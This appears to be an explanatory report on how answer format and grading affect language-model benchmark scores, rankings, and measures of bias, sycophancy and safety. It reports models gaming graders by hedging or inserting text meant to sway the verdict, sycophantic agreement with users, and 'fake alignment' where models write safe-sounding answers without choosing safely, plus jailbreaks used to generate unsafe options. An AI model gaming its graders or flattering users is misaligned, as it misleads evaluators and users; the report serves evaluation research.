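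The formula also shows when a grader can rank two models in the wrong order. If its error rates are the same for both models and add up to less than 100%, the better model will still have the higher expected score. Apart from chance variation in a small test, the order can reverse only if the grader makes errors at different rates for the two models.

### Exploiting, favoring and replacing the grader

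A model can earn undeserved credit by tailoring its replies to the grader, most simply by hedging. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 50% probability and another 40%. If it names only the first, it will be right half the time, but if it names both and the grader accepts any reply that contains the reference, it will pass 90% of the time. FactForm limits this by giving a reply with several candidate answers a quarter of the credit, so hedging can raise the expected score only if the model's best guess has less than a 25% chance of being right.

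Other replies are deliberately vague or contain text meant to influence the grader's verdict. Such tricks matter more when developers train or select models by the grader's verdicts, since whatever passes will then become more common, whether or not it is correct. Chandak and colleagues did not test their graders against manipulation, but they cite early signs that stronger models are harder to manipulate. They also suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the free-answer score, so that a model that did well only when a language model graded it would arouse suspicion.

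Graders may also favor answers from their own model or model family, which is called self-preference. It is well documented for reference-free judging, but a reference answer leaves less room for it, and Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of it in answer matching with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B. Chauhan and colleagues' grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people equally well on its own answers and on GPT-4o's. This doesn't rule out a preference, because the grader could have wrongly accepted its own answers as often as it wrongly rejected GPT-4o's. But it made errors on only a few percent of the answers, so any preference must have been small.

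A company can also withdraw a commercial grader, after which nobody can use it to grade newer models, and its replacement may be stricter or more lenient. Open models avoid this problem because evaluators can keep their own copies. Chandak and colleagues found that switching among their three open graders caused no statistically significant changes in how the tested models ranked, although the order was not identical. They still recommend that researchers agree on one grader for each benchmark. Evaluators who keep the original answers can regrade them all if they have to change graders.

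### Errors in reading multiple-choice answers

Defenders of free answers can reply that multiple-choice scoring makes errors too. When a model explains its reasoning before it chooses, scoring requires finding the chosen letter in the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The first searches the text for patterns such as "The answer is C". The second compares the letters' probabilities instead of using the text. The third uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers.

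Four people read 1,000 responses to questions from a corrected version of MMLU and recorded which option the model had chosen, if any. The table shows how well each method agreed with them, measured by Cohen's kappa. The xFinder figures are for its larger version, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Prompt | Pattern search | Letter probability | xFinder | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
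| No required format | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | n/a | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Required answer format | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Solved examples | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Extraction was least reliable when the models reasoned step by step. The pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of these responses, and in 11.3% of those on science and mathematics. The models' average accuracy was 57.6% when answers were extracted with the pattern search and 60.3% with xFinder. When the prompt required a particular format, the pattern search found no answer in only 0.6% of responses.

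xFinder has a more surprising weakness. One response argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". People recorded such contradictory responses as having no valid answer, but xFinder usually picked a letter. When Molfese and colleagues built a set of 1,000 responses whose conclusions contradicted their reasoning, it recognized only 1.9% of them as invalid.

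When Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous responses that didn't settle on any option, it sometimes answered the question itself. For one type of ambiguous response to ARC questions, it assigned a letter in 67.6% of cases, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. A model that had not chosen an answer would therefore have received credit on more than half of the questions.

This reply weakens the claim that multiple-choice grading is objective, but it doesn't show that the two formats are equally hard to grade. Molfese and colleagues tested only small models and designed the last two experiments to make xFinder fail. Most extraction errors can also be avoided easily by letting the model reason freely and then requiring its final answer in a fixed place. Chandak and colleagues did this with free answers, asking models to put the final answer between two tags and grading only that part.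 With a multiple-choice question, a program then only has to compare a letter, whereas the grader of a free answer still has to decide whether the words between the tags are right.

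## What each format costs in money, items and statistical precision

Grading is only one of four costs of a test. Someone also has to write the items, the model has to answer them, and the test needs enough items to give a precise score. The evaluator pays for writing once, but for answers and grades again with every new model:

total cost = writing + models × items × (running + grading)

This section counts the costs of running and grading per answer. Multiple choice makes grading almost free, but it can raise all the other costs. Someone has to write the distractors, models may write more when they see options, and lucky guesses make each item less informative, so the test needs more items to reach the same precision.

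### Running the model and grading its answers

Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Open-ended answers graded by answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with the large DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, and could cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

The saving came from shorter responses, since every model wrote less, on average, when it wasn't given the options. With options, a model typically began by solving the question without using them. If its answer wasn't on the list, it tried again or went through the options one by one. Matching added little to the cost.

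Suppose a model writes 1,200 tokens per question with options and 1,000 without. Open-ended questions are then cheaper if grading each answer costs less than the 200 tokens saved. Comparing two short phrases may cost less than that. A rubric with a dozen criteria, each checked in a separate query, probably won't, and neither will a grader that reasons at length. Open-ended questions would also not be cheaper for tasks that call for long answers, which cost more to write and to read, or for models that answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter.

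Human graders cost far more. In Chandak and colleagues' study of GPQA Diamond, each annotator spent about five minutes per question grading the responses of four models, or about 16.5 hours for all 198 questions. Experts who score long answers against a rubric could easily need more time, and adding a fifth model would require more grading.

Raman and colleagues compared 27 models on questions with and without answer options, spending $2,146.51 on OpenAI's models and 4.92 years of GPU time on the open ones. Nearly all of this must have gone to running the models, since a simple program graded the free answers. But the program could grade only numbers, formulas and other easily compared answers, so they kept grading costs down by leaving out items with other kinds of answers.

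### Multiple choice as a proxy during training

To follow a model's progress, developers have to test it repeatedly during training. Multiple-choice questions can be much cheaper for this than open-ended ones if the model doesn't have to write anything. In cloze scoring, the text of each option already exists, so the model can compute the probabilities of all the option's tokens in one pass. Writing takes one pass per token. Scoring four options therefore takes four passes, while writing a 200-token solution takes 200.

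In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) converted four benchmarks with written answers into cloze tests. They compared the two versions on eight open base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, at several points in training. The table shows the average time to test one model once on a single GPU. The last column shows the correlation between the two scores during training, where 1 is perfect.

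| Benchmark | Written answers | Cloze scoring | Speed-up | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.8 min | 7.1 min | 2.1 times | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 30.5 min | 2.3 min | 13.4 times | 0.87 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 71.7 min | 12.9 min | 5.5 times | 0.87 |
| HumanEvalPack (programming) | 114.9 min | 0.9 min | 130.6 times | 0.86 |

Hangya and colleagues report an average speed-up of more than 35 times, but most of that average comes from the programming benchmark. Running all four tests once would take about 232 minutes with written answers and 23 minutes with cloze scoring, which is about ten times faster.

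The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because almost any two scores that rise during training will correlate. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.71 even though the cloze score rose quickly and leveled off long before the written answers suddenly improved. A developer watching only the cloze score would have missed that improvement.

Multiple-choice scores can track written scores even when the distractors are crude. Hangya and colleagues tested two sets of distractors, one borrowed from the answers to other questions and one written by a language model. For a TriviaQA question asking which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, where the correct answer is Norway, the borrowed distractors were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", and the model-written ones were "Germany", "Italy" and "Poland". Overall, scores from the two sets tracked the written scores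 about equally well. The borrowed distractors worked better for smaller models, and the model-written ones worked slightly better for larger models.

Recording only the probability of the correct answer, without distractors, was faster still, up to 176 times faster than having the model write an answer. But on TriviaQA, this probability had a correlation of −0.58 with the written score, so the probability tended to fall as the model improved.

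Hangya and colleagues also predicted a model's next written score from its new cloze score and both scores at the three previous checkpoints. The average error was at most 5.4 percentage points. The method still requires some tests with written answers. *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*, a summary from the researchers' institute, Fraunhofer IIS, recommends keeping these tests for occasional spot checks. The experiment did not include larger models or models trained to reason at length before answering.

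### Writing distractors or losing items

Converting a multiple-choice benchmark to free answers reduces the number of usable items. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate whether the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro made sense without their options, and about 5,500 passed. They then drew a sample of 800 from these, and human annotators accepted 493, or 62%. At that rate, about 3,400 questions would pass both checks, or 28% of the benchmark. The true figure may differ, because they balanced the sample across subjects. GPQA Diamond kept a larger share, 126 of its 198 questions.

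Raman and colleagues' text filters kept 59% of the questions in MMLU-Pro and 62.81% of those in a collection that includes ARC, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. The collection's creators had already tried to remove questions that didn't suit open-ended answers, so the original benchmarks lost a larger share overall.

The MMLU-Pro questions that Chandak and colleagues kept are skewed towards science and mathematics. An evaluator can restore the balance by giving the remaining law and history questions extra weight, but the score then depends heavily on a few questions. Rewriting unclear stems or listing several acceptable answers would keep more questions but require more work from the writers.

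Converting free-answer questions to multiple choice keeps the questions but requires distractors. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, describe writing good ones as "time-consuming and labor-intensive" and offer an open model that generates them. They check, among other things, whether models rank in the same order with the generated distractors as with the originals. A matching order wouldn't rule out clues in the wording, which a classifier detected in several benchmarks with distractors written by language models. Chandak and colleagues expect that writing specific questions with short answers will be easier than writing better distractors, but they didn't measure the time either takes.

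### How many items a precise score needs

Suppose a model knows 60% of the items in a subject and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. An evaluator wants to estimate that 60% from a random sample of *n* items. With perfectly graded free answers, each item is right with probability 0.6, and the variance of the score is

0.6 × 0.4/*n* = 0.24/*n*

With four options, the model's expected accuracy is 70%. The variance of the raw accuracy is slightly lower, at 0.7 × 0.3/*n* = 0.21/*n*. But the evaluator has to correct for guessing, which means dividing by 0.75, and this also stretches the random error:

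0.21/(0.75² × *n*) = 0.373/*n*

The variance per item is 0.373 for multiple choice and 0.24 for free answers, so the multiple-choice test needs 56% more items to be equally precise. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with either 1,000 free answers or 1,556 multiple-choice items. Free answers are the cheaper way to reach this precision if each one costs less than 1.56 times as much to run and grade as a multiple-choice item.

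For a model that knows a share *s* of the items and guesses among *k* options, the calculation simplifies to

multiple-choice items needed per free answer = 1 + 1/[*s*(*k* − 1)]

The table shows how many multiple-choice items give the same precision as 100 perfectly graded free answers.

| Share of items the model knows | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 433 | 211 |
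| 30% | 433 | 211 | 137 |
| 60% | 267 | 156 | 119 |
| 90% | 211 | 137 | 112 |

Guessing reduces statistical precision most on hard multiple-choice tests, because most of a weak model's correct answers there are lucky guesses. Switching to open-ended questions therefore helps most on benchmarks that current models mostly fail.

For a model that knows the answers to 60% of GPQA Diamond, the 126 questions left after conversion to open-ended form give the same precision as 196 four-option items. The original has 198, so conversion loses almost no precision. MMLU-Pro has ten options, so the 3,400 or so questions that would pass both checks give only as much precision as about 4,000 of the original 12,000. The loss matters little in practice, because the standard error with 3,400 open-ended answers is already below 0.9 points. The change in the mix of subjects is probably a bigger problem.

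Grading errors reduce the advantage of free answers. The evaluator has to correct the observed score *q* for the grader's false-negative rate FN and false-positive rate FP, so the number of items needed, relative to perfect grading, becomes

*q*(1 − *q*)/[*s*(1 − *s*)(1 − FN − FP)²]

For the model that knows 60%, a grader that makes each kind of error 5% of the time raises the number of open-ended items required from 100 to 124. At 10%, the number rises to 159, slightly more than four-option multiple choice requires. With GPT-4o's error rates on the fire-safety questions, 15% and 3%, it would be 155, which would eliminate the open-ended format's entire advantage.

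These figures also assume that the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. If people estimated the 15% from a sample of 100 right answers, its standard error would be about 3.6 points, which would add an uncertainty of about 2.6 points to the corrected score. Testing the model on more questions doesn't reduce this added uncertainty, which shrinks only with more human grading.

Multiple choice has the same problem, since the true success rate of a guess may not be 1/*k*. Qwen3-4B answered 23% of MMLU-Pro items correctly when it saw only the options, compared with the 10% expected from blind guessing. If a model did that well on the items it didn't know, it would take 150 of these items to match the precision of 100 free answers, compared with 119 under blind guessing. Correcting for only 10% would also leave the six-point overestimate described earlier. Using all 12,000 items would reduce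 the standard error to about half a point but wouldn't remove that overestimate.

### Item response theory and the guessing parameter

Exam designers estimate the success rate of guessing separately for each question, using item response theory. Its three-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly:

P(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

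Here *b* is the item's difficulty, and the discrimination *a* determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. The guessing parameter *c* is that probability for someone whose ability is far too low for the item. It is close to 0 for most free answers and 0.25 for four equally tempting options. Obviously wrong options raise it, and a very tempting wrong option can lower it below 0.25.

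When a test-taker's ability equals the item's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50% if *c* is 0 and 62.5% if *c* is 0.25. The information the item gives about ability, as the theory defines it, is 0.25*a*² in the first case and 0.15*a*² in the second, so five multiple-choice items give as much information as three open-ended items. The formula in the previous section gives the same ratio for a model that knows half of the items.

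*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the theory to tests of language models and cites a 1981 extension by Barton and Lord, which adds an upper limit below 100% on the probability of passing an item. Free answers scored by an imperfect grader need both a lower and an upper limit, because a model that knows nothing still passes at the grader's false-positive rate (FP), and a perfect model passes at only 1 minus its false-negative rate (1 − FN).

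Estimating *c* requires results from many test-takers too weak to know the answer. Exam boards may have thousands of candidates, while a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. An estimate of *c* for a single benchmark item can therefore be very uncertain.

Human exams also have limited time, which favors multiple choice. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer compared the formats on two achievement tests in 1994 and found that multiple choice gave more information per minute of testing. A pupil who can answer a multiple-choice question in one minute may need five to write an answer. An hour then allows 60 multiple-choice questions or 12 written ones, and even with a bonus of 56% each, the 12 written answers give much less information.

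Models don't get tired, and an evaluator can run thousands of questions in parallel, so cost per answer matters more than answering time. In Chandak and colleagues' comparison, models used fewer tokens to write an answer than to choose one. Good questions for testing models are often scarce, so information per item matters more than it does when testing pupils. The human result still applies in part to long answers, which also cost more to produce and grade when models write them.

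### Repairing multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues argue for reforming multiple choice. They recommend free answers for many purposes but would keep multiple choice for testing comprehension and the ability to judge objective facts. They attribute many of the format's faults to careless test design, which they say exam writers learned to avoid long ago. Their proposals affect different parts of the cost formula.

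Some precautions against shortcuts make multiple-choice questions more expensive to write. Item writers can follow a published checklist, which requires, for example, that distractors be definitely wrong but not too easy to rule out. The same person or program should write the key and the distractors, so that a difference in style doesn't reveal the answer. Writers can also make pairs of questions with identical options but different keys, so that a model that ignores the question can get only one of them right. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". The first question is what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second is what increases moisture.

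Language models can do some of the checking. In one example, OpenAI's o1 used a checklist to flag faults in an MMLU item that had no correct answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, has three strong models answer each item without seeing the question and takes a majority vote. Using a single model gave similar overall trends but more noise, which fits Ovcharov's experience screening a legal exam with one model.

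Item response theory can help evaluators select items after models have taken the test. An item that only the best model solved is probably hard, while one that only the worst model solved may well have a wrong answer key. Both have the same success rate, but the second has negative discrimination, meaning that better models do worse on it. Evaluators can remove such items and keep the difficult ones that best separate strong models from weak ones. This makes the test harder without new questions, but only until models master those items too.

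Other proposals change the scoring. Negative marking deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer to a four-option question and nothing for an abstention. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers and abstains on the rest scores exactly 60. Because that score includes no lucky guesses, the test needs no more items than perfectly graded free answers would for the same precision. If the model guesses on the rest instead, its expected score is still 60, but the guesses add random error.

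*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested negative marking and several other schemes on 31 models. GPT models rarely abstained, so negative marking would do little to correct their scores for lucky guesses. Cohere's Command R+ abstained more than any other model. On ARC, it scored 89.0% under ordinary scoring, or about 85.3% after correction for chance, but only 82.2% under negative marking. It apparently skipped questions that it would have answered more accurately than chance.

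An unusual response format can also cause failures unrelated to knowledge. In elimination scoring, a model lists the options it considers wrong and earns credit for each one that is, but gets nothing if it lists the correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% on ARC under ordinary scoring and 14.2% under elimination. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes the Llama models' low scores to a reluctance to rule options out. But the 70B model also scored zero when it had to give a probability for each option, while the smaller 8B version scored 74.8%. The larger model may have failed to produce answers in a form the scoring program could read.

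The most expensive scheme lets a model keep answering until it is correct, with less credit for each further attempt. On four-option questions, the model earns full credit on the first attempt, two-thirds on the second, one-third on the third and nothing on the fourth. This rewards partial knowledge, but a blind guesser averages 50%, and every retry requires another run. On SuperGPQA, which has up to ten options, the scheme raised the median input from 1,602 tokens to 45,695 and the median output from 1,236 to 4,088.

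In return, this scheme's ranking of the models came closest to users' preferences on LLM Arena, where people vote on models' answers. A cheaper variant asks the model to review its first answer once. In a smaller test on ARC with GPT and open models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with LLM Arena's, compared with 0.86 for answering until correct and 0.79 for ordinary scoring.

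## Whether the format changes model rankings and measures of honesty or bias

A test can score two models too high and still rank them correctly. Blind guessing, for example, raises every multiple-choice score but doesn't change the expected order of the models. Any gain from the options beyond guessing, measured earlier as E, doesn't change that order either if it is the same for every model.

The ranking reverses only if the options raise the weaker model's score more than the stronger model's, by more than the original gap between them. Suppose model A scores 60% on free answers and model B scores 50%, and the multiple-choice version has four options.

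| | Free answers | With blind guessing | Options add 10 points to both | Options add 5 points to A, 20 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% |

Guessing shrinks A's lead from 10 points to 7.5, so B overtakes A if B's E is more than 7.5 points larger than A's. If A led by only one point on free answers, B would overtake it with an E just over 0.75 points larger. The format is therefore most likely to change the order of models with similar scores, such as those at the top of a leaderboard.

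### Rankings on exam questions and news questions

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models in both formats, using only the questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro that their annotators had judged suitable for free answers. Several models' rankings changed by a statistically significant amount. Without the options, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues find this rise plausible because companies typically optimize these models for chat, but they didn't test that explanation.

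Removing the options from GPQA Diamond lowered scores by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored 60%. Random guessing on the questions it missed would have raised its score only to 70%, so the options must have added at least another 10 points. Gains this large could differ considerably between models.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found gains of about the same size but no change in the chatbots' ranking. They tested six chatbots with web search on five-option questions about that day's BBC reports in six languages. The main test ran for 14 days in February 2026. On one day in April, they also asked the questions without options, which gave 850 pairs of answers.

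Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Blind guessing would have raised accuracy without options to about 76% or 77%, so the options added about 10 points more than guessing would explain. Individual chatbots lost between 11 and 22 points without options, but all three graders' scores ranked the six chatbots in the same order as the multiple-choice test.

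One likely reason the order held is that the chatbots' multiple-choice scores were far apart, ranging in the main test from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the next lowest score, 85.0%, which was 16 points above GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini could have overtaken GPT-5 on free answers only by losing over 16 points less than GPT-5 did, but it lost the most of any model. When weaker models lose more, removing the options widens the gaps between scores and keeps the order the same.

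The identical rankings are weaker evidence about the leading chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were within two points of each other in the main test, and a score of 95% on one day's 150 questions has a standard error of almost two points. Gemini 3 Pro also answered only 100 questions, in four of the six languages, so its April rank isn't based on the same set of questions as the others'. Chandak and colleagues had more chances to find a reversal, because their 17 models form 136 pairs, while six models form only 15.

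The type of question may also matter. In the main news test, 71.5% of the errors came from failing to find relevant material or from relying on a source that gave different details. A chatbot that hasn't found the right report is at a disadvantage in either format. An exam question gives a model more chance to work backward from the options or rule some out, and models differ in how well they do this. Raman and colleagues found the largest gains in reasoning models.

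Some of the loss on news questions could affect all the chatbots alike. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners come from India. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. A grader using 7% as the reference answer would reject the English figures. If the options included 7% but none of the English figures, a chatbot could infer that it needed another source.

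The graders are a less likely explanation for the difference between the studies. Both studies used answer matching. In the news study, all three graders agreed on 94.7% of answers, and the loss for any one chatbot differed by no more than four points between graders. Switching graders also made little difference to Chandak and colleagues' rankings. But the studies tested different models on different questions, so they can't show whether the spread of the models or the type of question mattered more.

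Based on research on human tests, we would expect model rankings to be fairly stable across formats. In a 2003 synthesis of earlier studies, the educational researcher Michael Rodriguez found that when both formats used the same question stems, the average correlation between people's scores on the two formats was close to 1 after correction for measurement error. The correlation was lower when the stems differed, particularly if the written questions were essays.

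This result may not carry over to language models. The correlation can be high across a class of students with very different abilities even if many students of similar ability change order between formats, and the leading models are often close together. The correlation was also corrected for measurement error, so it estimates how closely perfectly reliable tests would agree, while leaderboards rank models by uncorrected scores. Most students in a class have had similar practice with both formats, but developers can train a model heavily on multiple-choice questions. In the GLM4-9B experiment described earlier, such training raised the multiple-choice score without improving free answers.

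### Bias and sycophancy in two formats

Format can also change measures of how a model tends to behave. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the formats on tests of social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's stated opinions). The bias test, BBQ, gives the model a short passage about people from different social groups and asks a question about them. In the ambiguous items, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. In the sycophancy test, a user expresses an opinion and then asks a related question, and the model passes if it doesn't choose the answer that suits the user.

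Five models answered 220 items in both formats. In each format, they answered every item once directly and once through a procedure in which three calls to the model each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 answers. The procedure barely changed the overall scores, so the table pools both sets. For the first three tests, the table gives the share of answers that counted as unbiased, truthful or not sycophantic.

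| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Facts about AI systems | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models did better on MMLU when they saw the options, but worse on the three behavioral tests. With four options, blind guessing on the MMLU questions that the models missed would account for about six points of the 9.2-point difference. Three of the 50 stems also referred to options that the models couldn't see, and removing those items reduced the difference for direct answers from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

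The behavioral tests may show the opposite result because they accept far more answers. A reply to a question about bias only has to avoid saying something biased, so almost any text is acceptable, whereas almost any text would be wrong as a reply to a knowledge question. Removing the options therefore makes a knowledge question harder but can make a behavioral question easier. The options may also lead a model to choose an answer it might not have written unprompted, such as a common misconception or the one the user favors. Gringras raises both possibilities but didn't test either, and the flaws in TruthfulQA's options further complicate the comparison on that test.

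The sycophancy results varied greatly between models.

| Model | Multiple choice, 70 items | Free answer, same 70 items | Difference, in points | Multiple choice, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 | 11.0% |

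On the 70 matched items, GPT-5.2 ranked first in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 ranked first on free answers. Gringras presents this as an example of the format changing the models' ranking. But in a larger test from the main part of the study, shown in the last column, Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 in multiple choice too. GPT-5.2's lead may therefore reflect the choice of 70 items rather than a general effect of the format. The models' gaps between the two formats differ widely, which is better evidence that format matters than the change in first place.

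### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Gringras used a program to extract the chosen letter in multiple choice and a language model, with separate instructions for each test, to judge the free answers. The gaps therefore reflect the whole procedure, including the judge, and not just the format.

The earlier formula for grading errors shows how lenient the judge would have to be to create the gaps by itself. If the models' free answers were no better than their multiple-choice answers and the judge never rejected a good one, the judge would have to pass about 30% of the sycophantic answers to raise the sycophancy score from 33.7% to 53.3%. On BBQ, it would have to pass about 85% of the biased answers.

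Equal leniency toward every model can't explain these results either. If the judge had passed 30% of all sycophantic answers, GPT-5.2 would have risen to about 70% and Opus 4.6 to about 59%, but GPT-5.2 scored 60% and Opus 4.6 scored 75%. The judge could still have favored the way some models write.

Gringras's checks are inconclusive. A language model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no sign of lenient grading, but Gringras considers blinded grading by people a stronger check. Sycophantic and non-sycophantic open-ended answers had almost the same average length, so longer answers alone don't explain the higher score. The questions about AI systems were meant as a control, but with only ten items, the 95% confidence interval for their gap ran from −16 to +15 points. Opus 4.6, which had the largest sycophancy gap, was also the main model Gringras used to build the evaluation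 software.

Another part of the study shows how much a scoring rule can change a conclusion. Gringras tested whether models behave differently inside scaffolds, programs that have a model work through a task in several steps. Some of the prompts tested whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. An earlier version of the study used a keyword classifier that looked for phrases typical of refusals, but Gringras later replaced it with a language model. The two methods agreed only weakly across 11,622 responses (kappa = 0.35).

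Scoring with the keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The rate at which intermediate steps leaked information was 39.3% when scored by the classifier and 4.4% when scored by the language model. One measure of DeepSeek's behavior fell by 14.2 points under the classifier but rose by 3.6 under the language model. These findings concern scaffolds rather than question formats, but open-ended answers depend on the same kind of scoring decision.

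A scaffold can also change the format without the evaluator noticing. In one type, called map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and then combines the results. The final call received the answer options, but the calls for the individual parts rarely did. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% with direct questions to 64.2% with map-reduce.

Gringras then included the answer options in every call on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Models scored higher with free answers than with multiple choice on both tests, so leaving out the options doesn't always lower a score. The models in the scaffold had a harder task because they had to choose a letter after doing most of their work without seeing what the letters stood for.

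### Two earlier views of safety tests

Researchers already disagreed in 2023 about whether multiple-choice safety tests show how models behave. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) compiled *SafetyBench*, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as offensiveness, mental health, privacy and illegal activities, so that a program could score models cheaply and accurately. They reported that the understanding of safety it measured was correlated with the safety of what models wrote.

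Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, found that models scored much higher on safety in open-ended questions than in multiple choice. They wrote questions on fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and social ethics, each in both formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe options, and they used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to get the unsafe ones. On average, 14 models gave safe free answers to 94.7% of the questions but passed only 50.9% in multiple choice. Baichuan2-13B scored 100% on the open-ended questions and 45.3% in multiple choice.

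Wang and colleagues conclude that some models had learned the style of a safe answer without understanding what makes it safe, which they call fake alignment. They checked whether the models could handle multiple choice in general by giving them 100 science questions in both formats. The models averaged 76.2% with options and 81.5% without, a much smaller gap than on the safety questions.

They also trained two of the weakest models on the text of the safe options. Both models then answered every open-ended question safely. But in multiple choice, ChatGLM2-6B improved only from 17.3% to 29.3%, and MOSS fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write acceptable answers without learning to choose them, though it doesn't show why the choice is difficult.

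The scoring rule explains part of the gap. For the safety questions, the experimenters used the strict rule described earlier, which gives credit only if the model chooses correctly in every order of the options. They don't describe using it for the science questions. With two options shown in both orders, a random guesser would pass 25% of the time, and a model that always chose the first option would never pass. Scores as low as MOSS's may therefore reflect position bias. The standard for free answers was easier, because an answer passed if GPT-4 found nothing harmful in it, as would normally be the case for a refusal.

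The table gives the percentage scores of several models on both tests and shows how much two multiple-choice tests can differ. Random guessing would score 36.7% on SafetyBench.

| Model | SafetyBench, English | *Fake Alignment*, multiple choice | *Fake Alignment*, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 70.4 | 45.3 | 100.0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 69.9 | 17.3 | 85.3 |
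| Vicuna-33B | 68.6 | 57.3 | 85.3 |

ChatGLM2-6B did nearly as well as Baichuan2-13B on SafetyBench but far worse on Wang and colleagues' test. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the difference must come from the questions, the prompts, the scoring rule or the exact version of the model. A low score on Wang and colleagues' test therefore doesn't show that a model will do badly on multiple-choice safety questions in general.

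The two positions are also more compatible than they look, because Zhang and colleagues claim a correlation, and scores can correlate even when one format gives much higher results than the other. Across the 14 models in *Fake Alignment*, the published scores for the two formats correlate at about 0.46. Models that scored higher on multiple-choice questions tended to write safer answers, but the correlation was too weak to predict one score from the other. The open-ended scores also varied little, because every model scored at least 85%.

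### What a choice or a written answer reveals about behavior

Choosing an approved option may show only that a model knows the norm. A model could recognize that the fair answer to a question about two job applicants is "cannot be determined" and still make a biased remark about them in a letter. Multiple choice is closer to how a model is used when it has to choose from a fixed list, for example when sorting applications or selecting an agent's next action. Wang and colleagues defend the format partly for this reason.

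A free answer is closer to what a chatbot's users see, but the model may avoid giving a definite answer. Gringras tested this on ten BBQ items by instructing GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to name a person. Both models' ordinary free answers to these items had all been judged safe. Under the new instruction, only eight of GPT-5.2's answers and four of DeepSeek's were, although the judge still accepted well-justified refusals to choose. Gringras had selected the items based on earlier multiple-choice results, so these proportions may not hold for BBQ as a whole. But they suggest that some of the safe answers depended on the model being allowed not to choose.

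Avoidance doesn't seem to explain most of the BBQ gap. About four-fifths of the gap came from the 28 items whose passage contained the answer, so saying that the answer is unknown would be wrong. On these items, the models scored 91.1% with options and 99.3% without. A classifier labeled 320 of the 600 free answers as hedging, the same as the number of answers to ambiguous items. This is consistent with models hedging only when they should, although Gringras's saved summary doesn't show which answers got the label.

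Open-ended questions measure sycophancy more directly than multiple-choice ones, because the concern is what a model tells a user who has expressed a view. However, a judge has to classify replies that neither agree nor disagree with the user, such as a balanced list of arguments. Counting these replies as resistance to sycophancy would reward a model for never taking a position. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting agreement, disagreement and avoidance separately.

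In either format, a model may also agree with the user because it would have given anyone the same answer. Asking the question again with no stated opinion and with the opposite one would show whether the user's view changed the answer. This comparison matters more than the choice of format, because researchers can't identify sycophancy from a single answer.

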